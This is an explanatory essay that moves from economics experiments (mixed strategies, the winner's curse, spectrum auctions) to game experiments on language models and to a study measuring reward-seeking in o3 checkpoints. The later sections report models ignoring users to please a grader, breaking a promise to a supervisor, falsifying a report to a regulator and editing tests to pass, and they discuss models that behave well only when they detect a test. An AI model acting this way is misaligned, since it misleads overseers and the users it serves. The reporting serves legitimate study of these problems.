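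Wooders also reanalysed the Spanish data and disputed the original finding. Footballers who chose an action too often in the first half of the session tended to choose it too rarely in the second, as if correcting their totals, which someone randomising independently each round wouldn't do. On this and other measures, the students were closer to the theory than the professionals.

The evidence for minimax in real matches is now much stronger than the evidence that the skill transfers to other games. If it doesn't transfer, minimax could still be right about expert play even when students fail to follow it in the laboratory, and we can't predict from tennis players' success how anyone will behave in a new game.

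### The winner's curse

Professionals' experience has also turned out to be narrow in auctions. In a common-value auction, such as one for an oil field, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. Each company makes its own estimate, and the one with the highest estimate usually wins. That estimate is probably too high, so a company that bids close to it will tend to lose money. Engineers at an oil company described this "winner's curse" in 1971 and suggested that it explained poor returns on offshore leases.

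The winner's curse is hard to confirm with oil leases because a poor return could also be due to bad luck. John Kagel and Dan Levin could test for it in the laboratory because they set the item's true value themselves. In their 1986 experiments, each bidder saw a private estimate that was equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance ε (epsilon) of the true value. The highest bidder won and paid that bid.

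With *n* bidders, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) on average. If ε is $12, the average excess is $7.20 with four bidders and $9 with seven. If all bidders bid $8 below their estimates, the winner would make an average of 80 cents per auction in the group of four and lose an average of $1 in the group of seven. In equilibrium, bidders bid almost $12 below their estimates whatever the group size, so the winner earns an average of about $4.80 in the group of four and $3 in the group of seven.

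Kagel and Levin's subjects had already taken part in earlier auctions. In groups of three or four, they made money and were reasonably close to equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively, although in theory they had almost no reason to, and on average the winners lost money.

The winner's curse also matters to sellers. In theory, a seller should publish any information about what the item is worth, because bidders who are less afraid of overpaying will bid more. Publishing information raised revenue in the small groups but reduced it in the large ones, where it showed people that they had been bidding too much. An auctioneer needs to know whether the bidders suffer from the curse before deciding what to tell them.

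According to List, a 2008 study he did with Glenn Harrison found that professionals avoid the winner's curse when the experiment resembles the auctions they know, but fall for it like students when the format is unfamiliar. They seem to have learned what works in their own market rather than the principle behind it.

### Preparing to sell the airwaves

In 1993 Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences for radio spectrum. The licences were hard to auction because they can be worth more together than apart, since a phone company may want to cover neighbouring regions. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, economists advising phone companies, proposed selling many licences at once in repeated rounds of bidding, with none sold until bidding had stopped on all of them. Theorists could not work out the equilibrium of such an auction in realistic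 cases, so Charles Plott and others at Caltech tested the rules in the laboratory.

A small example shows the main worry. Suppose company A values two licences at $10 million together but nothing separately. Company B would pay $4 million for the first, and company C would pay $7 million for the second. A outbids B at $4 million and then finds C still bidding on the second. If A gives up, it has wasted $4 million. If it outbids C at $7 million, it gets both licences for $11 million and loses only $1 million, so it keeps bidding. The licences then produce $10 million of value instead of the $11 million they would have produced with B and C.

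The ratio of those two figures, 91%, is the auction's efficiency. Caltech researchers used the same measure to compare ways of scheduling time on NASA's Deep Space Network. Calculating efficiency requires knowing what each bidder would gain from every possible outcome. Experimenters know this because they induced the values, but the FCC could never calculate efficiency for a real auction.

The trials could therefore compare rules on a measure unavailable in the field. John Ledyard, David Porter and Antonio Rangel reported in 1997 that selling items simultaneously was more efficient than selling them one after another, and that letting people bid on whole packages helped when items were worth much more together. The trials could also reveal errors in the software and gaps in the rules before billions of dollars depended on them. A design that fails with a few students and simple values is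 unlikely to do better with experienced firms and complicated values.

An auction design that worked in the laboratory could still run into problems outside it. The first auction, in July 1994, ran smoothly and raised about $617 million, but revenue doesn't show whether the right companies got the licences. Later auctions had problems that depended on conditions the experiments hadn't reproduced. In 1996 a company called NextWave bid about $4.7 billion in an auction that let small businesses pay in instalments, and then went bankrupt.

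Bidders also used the rules in ways nobody had intended. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz describe how US West competed with McLeod for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod understood from the last three digits why it was being punished, and stopped bidding in Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of preset amounts. Laboratory subjects who meet for an afternoon have less time to think of such tricks than firms that hire game theorists to look for them.

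### People who know they are being studied

In 2007 Levitt and List raised a different objection to laboratory results. Subjects know that someone is recording what they do, and may behave better than they otherwise would. The concern is greatest for experiments on fairness, where one choice is obviously nicer than the other. Developers who test AI models worry about a similar problem, called evaluation awareness.

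List's 2026 paper puts this into a formula. A person weighs their own gain, π, against a moral or social payoff, *M*:

*U* = (1 − ψ)π + ψ*M*

The weight ψ (psi) applies to the moral payoff, and 1 − ψ applies to money. ψ rises when people know they are being studied. Suppose a dealer can give a customer a better trading card at a cost of $10, and doing so has a moral payoff equivalent to $15. With ψ at 0.3, the weighted cost is $7 and the weighted moral payoff is $4.50, so the dealer keeps the better card. If being studied raises ψ to 0.5, the weighted cost falls to $5 and the weighted moral payoff rises to $7.50, so the dealer gives the customer the better card.

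List had tested this with real dealers in 2006. When dealers knew they were in an experiment, those offered more money supplied better cards. List then sent buyers to make similar offers at a trading-card show without telling the dealers it was a study, and the link between price and quality changed sharply. Colin Camerer argued that the card study's evidence was weaker than List had claimed, and that laboratory and field results usually agree when researchers compare closely matched situations.

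Giving in dictator games also depends on more than whether dictators are observed. Most dictators usually give something, but List cites a 2002 experiment by Cherry and colleagues in which over 95% gave nothing when they had earned the money and were fully anonymous. Both changes probably contributed. In another experiment, List kept the same options for giving but also let dictators take money from the other person, and far fewer gave any.

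Scrutiny is a much less plausible explanation for the results on mixed strategies. Showing an Ace is no more virtuous than showing a Two, and penalty takers come close to equilibrium in front of thousands of people.

### What each kind of experiment measures

Economists have to some extent abandoned the laboratory. The share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000. List, who did much to make field experiments popular, thinks this is a mistake. He distinguishes four kinds of experiment.

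| Design | Subjects | Task | Do they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students | Artificial | Yes |
| Artefactual field | People from the relevant market | Artificial | Yes |
| Framed field | People from the relevant market | Natural | Yes |
| Natural field | People from the relevant market | Natural | No |

The footballers playing cards were in an artefactual field experiment, and the dealers at the show were in a natural field experiment. In List's account, a laboratory estimate can differ from the effect in a real market for four reasons: the people are different, the task is artificial, they know they are being studied, and only volunteers take part. Each step down the table removes at least one of these reasons. Two designs can produce different results without either being wrong, because they measure different quantities.

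A natural field experiment removes all four differences, but only for the market it was run in. List gives the example that a result from a shop's customers in Atlanta in 2026 may not hold in Phoenix in 2030. A natural field experiment also gives up most of the control that makes a theory testable. When List and his colleagues studied bidding in a field auction, they acknowledged that they were testing the theory's assumptions about the setting and about behaviour together. A laboratory experimenter can build the setting to match the theory, but subjects may still misread it. For example, people used to dealing with neighbours and colleagues may play a one-time game as if they will meet the other player again.

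List is right that each method supplies something the other lacks. In the auctions, researchers needed the laboratory to measure efficiency and the real sales to discover the coded bids. His formula is less useful for predicting how large a difference to expect. It adds up the four sources as if they were separate, but the professionals avoided the winner's curse only when the format was familiar, so the effect of changing the people depended on the task. A researcher who had tested professionals only in the unfamiliar format would have concluded that experience made no difference.

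## Running the same games on language models

A researcher can observe a language model's first encounter with a game thousands of times, rather than once as with a person, by starting a new conversation for each decision. This deals with Nash's objection to Flood and Dresher, since a model with no record of past rounds can't retaliate for them. But a model has no known use for money, so an experimenter who tells it that an outcome pays $10 has no way to make the $10 an incentive.

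### Matching pennies without payment

Foster gave six models the version of matching pennies in which Goeree and Holt had raised Row's prize. Three were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and three were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. In the prompt, Foster listed both players' earnings in dollars and described the opponent only as "another participant". Foster did not mention equilibrium, suggest randomising or tell the model to maximise its earnings, and did not pay out any money.

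The row player's prize for matching on Top was two, four or eight times the smallest payoff. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, whatever the prize. At the highest prize, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, compared with 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects.

The human and model figures come from different kinds of samples. The human figure comes from 25 students who each chose once, while each model's figure comes from hundreds of replies by the same model. Sampling a model this way is more like asking the same question hundreds of times of one person who forgets each earlier answer. The large number of replies shows precisely how that model behaves with those prompts, but six models are still a small sample.

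Most of the models, playing as Column, chose Left less often when Row's prize rose from two to four times the smallest payoff, as the theory predicts. Their choices hardly changed when the prize rose to eight times that payoff, although Left's share should have fallen from 25% to 12.5%. Nemotron, one of the open-weight models, chose Left about 47% of the time at both prizes, because it picked whichever action the prompt listed first in 95.5% of its replies as Column.

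Foster could see this because each game came in 12 versions, which used three pairs of letters to name the actions and varied which letter named which action and which action was listed first. At the lowest prize, where the equilibrium is an even mixture for both players, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Half the prompts listed Top first, so its overall share of Top was exactly 50%, the same as in equilibrium. But it wasn't mixing, and an opponent who knew the order could have beaten it every time. The other five models followed the order in at least 96% of their replies. When models answered without reasoning, the letters also affected their choices. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was named Z than when it was named W.

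This casts doubt on some apparent successes for equilibrium. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. But Affonso randomised the option labels, so a model with a fixed preference for one label can also end up choosing each action about half the time.

### Choosing a mixture and carrying it out

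A model that fails to mix properly may have chosen the wrong probabilities, or it may be unable to act on the right ones. Foster distinguished between these explanations with a second task without an opponent or prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other letter the rest of the time.

With reasoning on, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter, even when told to pick it only two thirds of the time. Reasoning roughly doubled Qwen3.8's average error, from 9 to 18 percentage points. Showing the models their own earlier choices didn't produce random play either. Gemma 4 made 48 sequences of ten choices at even odds and chose each letter exactly five times in every sequence. Independent choices would split evenly in only about 12 of the 48. The Spanish footballers in Wooders's reanalysis seemed to correct their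 totals in a similar way.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and their errors fell to about what chance alone would produce. In the game, they also had to decide whether randomising was worthwhile.

| Model | Used the tool at the two higher prizes | Average distance from equilibrium shares |
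|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly always | 2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 5 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (highest prize only) | 12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19 points |

The models that declined the tool may still have found the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of replies from the games without the tool, and every one from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium mixture and then gave reasons for choosing a single action. One described equilibrium play as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. This isn't a mistake in a single game, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mixture.

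The habit hurts a model when opponents can learn it. Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best response and tested that response on the other half. Even with the tool available, the opponent earned roughly 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the models, but made no clear gain against Haiku and Luna. A card player's bad habits hurt only that player, but an opponent who has studied one copy of a model may be able to exploit the others.

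### Guilt, envy and a flat response to payoffs

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in three games that leave more room for generosity than matching pennies does: the ultimatum game, a trust game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each game had six sets of payoffs. In an earlier study by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger, 112 people had played the same games.

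GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in the prisoner's dilemma 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. It returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. People's first-mover cooperation ranged from 18% to 43% depending on the payoffs, while the model's stayed between 94% and 100%. When asked what others would do, the model estimated first-mover cooperation at only 53%.

Lu and colleagues summarised these choices with Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters, which they call envy (α) and guilt (β), plus a "Kantian" weight (κ). A player with a high κ cares about what they would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. They estimated envy at 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people, guilt at 0.61 and 0.24, and the Kantian weight at 0.05 and 0.10.

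Most of the predicted cooperation comes from the guilt parameter. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points, while defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 90 and the cooperator 10, a gap of 80. If we leave out the small Kantian term, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2 to a player with GPT-4o's guilt parameter. That is less than 45, so the player cooperates. A player with the human value would defect, because defecting is then worth 70.8.

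Lu and colleagues interpret the model's flat response as insensitivity to payoffs and suggest that the model may follow a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. Their games can't establish this for the second mover. Defecting is most tempting in the version above, so a player with a guilt of 0.61 would return cooperation in all six versions, as would a player with a fixed rule. Cutting the reward for mutual cooperation from 45 to 35 would have separated the two, because the player with guilt would then defect. Lu and colleagues also warn that their parameters only describe behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside the model.

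Such generosity is not typical of language models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same games, though they did accept offers in the ultimatum game.

### Training in place of payment

Researchers cannot pay a model, so *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the payoffs and telling the model to maximise them as the nearest substitute. In tests of four models, these hypothetical incentives had little effect on how consistently the models chose. The answer format mattered more, as replacing an open answer with a list of options significantly changed the results for 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

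Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, is another way to control preferences. Lu and colleagues tried it after finding that instructions to be selfish or moral did not fix GPT-4o's behaviour. They wrote a utility function, calculated the best choice for many sets of payoffs, and trained a copy of GPT-4o on 400 of the answers and the reasoning behind them. They trained another copy the same way using a second function. In most of the examples, the intended type of player would choose differently from other types. They then estimated both copies' parameters from new plays of the original games.

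| Version of GPT-4o | Envy | Guilt | Kantian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| "Rational": target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Rational": result | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| "Moral": target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Moral": result | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The training clearly changed the model, but it did not produce a selfish player. The rational version always defected as second mover, as a selfish player would. But it always cooperated as first mover, even when, by its own stated expectations, cooperating would earn about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperating was the best first move in too many of its training examples. In the ultimatum game, it refused every offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. The original GPT-4o had accepted that offer about half the time, so the training made the model less selfish on this decision.

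A simpler preference was easier to instil. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. They scored each portfolio as

*V* = *μ* − *b*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

where *μ* is the expected return in percent, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *b* measures dislike of risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 45. If *b* is 0.0001, the scores are about 5.0 and 11.8, so the riskier portfolio wins. If *b* is 0.0045, they are about 4.4 and 2.2, and the safer one wins.

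An open-weight model computes a numerical score for every possible next token, so Buchanan and Foster could read how strongly it favoured one letter over the other instead of inferring this from repeated choices. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to match the score differences implied by those two values of *b*. On portfolios not used in training, the estimates of *b* were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster write that both target values lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Their own standard errors put both just outside, though the misses are far too small to matter to an investor.

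Whether fine-tuning can replace payment depends on how well it meets Smith's conditions. Nonsatiation is the easiest to meet, since both trained copies always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Saliency is harder, because a paid subject's choice has consequences under a known rule, while a fine-tuned model's choice has none. The experimenter instead relies on training to keep the model's choices tied to the payoffs in new situations. This worked for new portfolios, but not when the rational GPT-4o faced a low offer.

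Dominance requires the instilled preference to outweigh everything else that affects the choice. Training helped the Llama models treat two identical portfolios alike regardless of their labels. But in the more risk-averse copy, adding a clearly inferior third portfolio affected the choice between the other two more than it had before training. As for privacy, researchers could in principle show a model everyone's payoffs and train it to disregard the other player's. Lu and colleagues tried this with the rational version, but its choices still showed nearly as much guilt as people's do.

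Payment has another advantage that training lacks. An experimenter who pays subjects knows the payment rule before anyone chooses, whereas the only evidence that training has instilled a preference is the model's later choices. If those choices come from the game that is supposed to test equilibrium, a surprising result could mean that the theory is wrong or that the training didn't take. A researcher would need to check the preference first, in tasks without an opponent, and only then run the game. (Training can also instil a belief about what a grader rewards, which is closer to a promise of payment because it leaves the model's existing motives alone.)

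### How far a result carries

Teo fitted level-k reasoning to Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that a model's level depended on its size and stayed fixed during a game. In a ten-round public-goods game, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose instead of declining as people's do. The models cooperated more when the prompt said the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's less likely outputs more frequent, spread out the choices but didn't reproduce the human mixture of shallow and deep reasoners.

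Larger and newer models can behave differently. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may not apply backward reasoning to such choices.

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size or generation did. Rates also varied widely between successive models from the same developer. They rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The OpenAI comparison exaggerates the effect of generation,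 because Nano models are smaller than Mini models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Even so, someone replacing a model with its successor can't assume the new one will play the same way.

Low cooperation can also have several causes. A language model that takes too much from a shared stock may put little weight on its partner's payoff, or it may not have planned beyond the current round. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) therefore estimated preferences and decision errors together. Their behavioral model includes weights on the player's own money, the partner's money, inequality and the environment. It also allows for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional random choices. They used scripted partners and told the language model each partner's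 rule, so that wrong guesses about the partner would not distort the estimates.

Abels and colleagues had three open-weight models play three games about shared costs and resources, under instructions describing 24 sets of priorities. The models also answered 15 sets of questions, most of them adapted from standard economic tests of generosity, fairness and concern for the environment. Preferences estimated from the questions did not consistently predict how the models played, but preferences and errors estimated from one game helped predict play in the other two.

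### Certifying models with games

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose using such games to certify AI systems before companies deploy them. An accredited evaluator would have a system play games suited to its intended job, such as repeated price-setting for a system that will set prices or a trust game for one that will manage other people's money. The evaluator would estimate the system's preferences, test it in more realistic simulations, and report whether it met a recognised standard. Developers would not have to publish the system's code or parameters. If a certified system later caused harm, a court would presume that its developer had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance, to give insurers a reason to demand good tests.

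A developer might train a system to recognise the famous games and cooperate in them. Chen and colleagues would respond by varying the payoffs, wording and setting so widely that nobody could prepare for every case, and by treating cooperation that ignores the payoffs as a warning sign. They would also treat deliberate test detection as the law treats devices that cheat car emissions tests. These measures would catch a crude trick, but not a system that responds sensibly to payoffs whenever it recognises a test and behaves differently elsewhere.

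A more basic problem, even for honest developers, is that good behaviour in a stylised game may not predict behaviour on the job. Chen and colleagues accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to build it. As evidence that it can, they report that training GPT-4o on the moral examples raised its score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules from 0.22 to 0.84. This large side effect shows that training on examples from games can change behaviour elsewhere, but it does not show that an evaluator could have predicted the change from the model's guilt or Kantian weight.

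The profiles are not yet stable enough for a certificate. Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the same GPT-4o experiment, but the first paper reports an envy value of 0.18, slightly above the human value, while the second reports less than a quarter of the human value. The version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues tested often refused 15 points to take 10, but a slightly later version was willing to accept $1 out of $100 every time in Wang and colleagues' ultimatum game.

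Chen and colleagues' best safeguard is to limit each certificate to a particular version of a model with particular instructions, tools and powers. The certificate would lapse when any of these changed. Lu and colleagues' pricing simulation shows why it should specify the instructions. When two copies of GPT-4o competed as sellers, they charged close to the monopoly price under a prompt that encouraged collusion, and only modestly more than the competitive price under one that stressed competition. Testing a pricing system with its real instructions would help an evaluator predict the prices it will set. The results from Abels and colleagues give much less reason to certify the system as fair or cooperative in general.

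## Testing whether training makes models seek reward

A certificate based on games is worth little if a system plays well only because it expects a grader to score the games. Reinforcement learning might produce such systems, because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training task, whereas knowing how to sort a list helps in only a few. A model could pick up a general habit of pleasing its grader. But it could also score well without any notion of a grader, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training task. We can't determine by argument alone which of these happens.

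### Two models that act alike

A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intentions, unless the grader makes a mistake or is absent. More training may not remove this approval-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward and leaves training nothing to penalise.

One way to look for reward-seeking is to read the model's reasoning. Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint knowingly disregarded the user. In tests meant to bring out such behaviour, an early and a late checkpoint mentioned the grader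 in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted it in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions must have come without any mention of the grader, so written reasoning misses part of the behaviour. It can also mislead, since a model may discuss the grader and then act for some other reason.

Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking by what a model would have done if it had believed something different about its grader. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes.

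### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

Stating the new belief in the prompt would be the easiest way to change what a model believes, but a capable model might not accept the statements in these experiments, because they are false and often implausible. It might also recognise that it is being tested. In one prompted trial, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that, so a reward-seeker would have looked loyal to users.

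Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes articles, memos and textbook passages about a world in which some claim is true, and researchers train the model they are studying on this text. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. One was the transcript of a fictional meeting at which OpenAI's leadership treated double quotation marks as a matter of core values. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never what AI models did, because the model being trained could otherwise imitate the models it had read about.

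Most of the claims concerned programming style. In the language Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension", and both work equally well. The choice of quotation marks is just as arbitrary. If one style were better, a model might choose it regardless of what it believed about the grader. Nash and his co-authors had recommended games with no obviously fair outcome for a similar reason.

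The first version of the experiment failed. It used documents to change the model's belief about one authority at a time, such as the grader or the users, but the model's style shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that this happened because they inferred one authority's preferences from another's. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

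The researchers solved this by making the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The table shows how each kind of model should respond.

| The model follows | Grader rewards comprehensions, users want loops | Grader rewards loops, users want comprehensions |
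|---|---|---|
| The grader | More comprehensions | Fewer comprehensions |
| The users | Fewer comprehensions | More comprehensions |
| Neither | No difference | No difference |

The measure is the share of programs with comprehensions in the first condition minus the share in the second. It should be positive for a reward-seeker, negative for a model that follows users, and about zero for a model that follows neither. Goeree and Holt's matching pennies experiment worked similarly, since one theory predicted that raising Row's prize would change Row's choices and another predicted that it would not. A general tendency to use comprehensions would appear in both copies and cancel out, as a habit of picking the first option would in a pair of games. But Goeree and Holt changed a prize that they actually paid, whereas this test changes only the model's belief about rewards and rewards neither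 style.

Differences in percentage points can mislead when a behaviour is very common or very rare, so the researchers mostly compare odds. A rise from 60% to 90% multiplies the odds by six, from 1.5 to 9. A rise from about 94% to 99%, only five points, also multiplies them by six.

### Trying the method on models with known aims

Smith could tell whether his markets had reached equilibrium because he had set the traders' values himself. Højmark and colleagues likewise needed models whose aims they had set, so they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They first instructed each copy to serve its assigned authority and kept the transcripts in which it did. They then removed all mention of the instructions and trained the copy on the edited transcripts.

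On short Python problems, the method identified all three aims correctly. When the grader's preference conflicted with the users', the copy trained to please the grader changed its use of comprehensions by 81 points between the two conditions. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average.

The researchers blame that copy's training rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the user-pleasing copy had learned its aim least well. An explanation like this could be used to dismiss any unfavourable result, but the researchers give some reason to accept it. Training did move the copy towards users compared with the original model, and in earlier attempts the lean towards the grader shrank as training became longer and more varied. The explanation would no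 longer hold if a thoroughly trained copy still sided with the grader.

### Promises and the grader

After the method worked on most of the known cases, Højmark and colleagues applied it to four checkpoints of o3. These came from a training run meant to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

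On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority opposed it. Their choices changed little in conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents, the gaps in those conflicts should have widened too. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

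The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise. In one task, it has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the job turns out to require the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
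|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises in the right-hand column, where a model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken more. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing made its odds of breaking the promise about 68 times higher, and the early checkpoint's about twice as high. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests that were going to fail, made the promise, and then used the tool anyway. The pattern held in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

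The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that learning the grader rewarded finishing made it dishonest. The change came from the other documents, which made it honest by teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both kept mentioning honesty. This shared effect cannot by itself explain the difference between the two conditions, but it means neither percentage alone is a good guide to how often the original model broke its promise.

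### Reward hackers and a failed replication

If the method measures a real tendency, it should also give high readings for models that cheat to get reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues had not trained these models, and had never mentioned this way of cheating in their documents.

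The gap in the use of comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three opponents, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more strongly reward-seeking, and the measurements are consistent with that. But Kimi's smaller rise is hard to interpret, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and OpenAI's leadership, and nobody knows how a model from another company relates those to its own situation.

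The o3 result comes from one training run, so it needs replication. In December 2026, a researcher who writes as vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer.

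Perhaps Olmo's training doesn't produce reward-seeking, in which case the o3 result applies only to some kinds of training. Or perhaps the documents didn't implant the facts well enough for Olmo to act on them. Højmark and colleagues revised their recipe many times before it worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause. Models could often state an implanted fact when asked but failed to use it in a task. One way to tell would be to train a copy of Olmo to please its grader and give it the same documents. If the gap appeared in that copy, the null result for the ordinary Olmo would be much stronger evidence that its training doesn't produce reward-seeking. Because vigji published the code, documents and outputs, somebody else could run this check.

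### How a trait becomes more common

Even if o3 did become more reward-seeking, the experiment doesn't explain why. For that, researchers need a theory of how training makes a trait more or less common. Soubki and colleagues' version of the Price equation is an exact account of the change. Give every output a score *s*, which is 1 if the output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The average score, *T*, is then the share of outputs with the trait. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω (omega), which averages 1 because probabilities must still add up to 1. Soubki and colleagues show that

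change in *T* = covariance of ω and *s* + average of ω × (change in *s*)

The first term measures selection, or how much outputs with the trait gained or lost probability. The second measures how much the score of the same output changed after the step. The score can change if it depends on the model's internal activity. For traits that one can read from the text, such as flattery, the second term is zero because the same sentence gets the same score whichever checkpoint produced it.

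Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these earn a reward, compared with 40% of the rest. Overall, 42% of answers earn a reward. If a training step scales each answer's probability in proportion to its chance of reward, ω is 60/42, or 1.43, for answers that involve reasoning about the grader and 40/42, or 0.95, for the others. The share of answers that involve this reasoning rises from 10% to 14.3%. This rise of 4.3 points equals the covariance, which is 0.1 × 1.43 − 0.1 = 0.043.

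The two figures have to agree because the equation follows from the definitions, so it would hold for any training method, including one that made a model worse. Soubki and colleagues calculate ω from the probabilities before and after each step, so they need the trained model before they can apply the formula. The close match they found between estimated and measured changes therefore shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms, but it does not confirm a theory of what training rewards. To forecast anything, a researcher has to add a claim about what determines ω, and that claim can be wrong.

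One of their experiments does test such a claim. They trained a small model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person. They rewarded only correct answers, and varied how often the hints were right from 10% to 90% of the time. If training favours whatever goes along with reward, models trained with reliable hints should become more obedient to hints in general, including wrong ones. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the final test, so changing the hints' accuracy was enough to produce obedience.

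### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking differs from obedience to hints because it could help in almost any task. An essay called *Physics of RL* builds a simplified model of how this might matter. It sorts a model's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and follows the success rate of each. The difference between the two rates is the skill gap. If *p* is the share of reward-seeking answers, the core of the model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which the growth of *p* is proportional to

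*p*(1 − *p*) × (skill gap)

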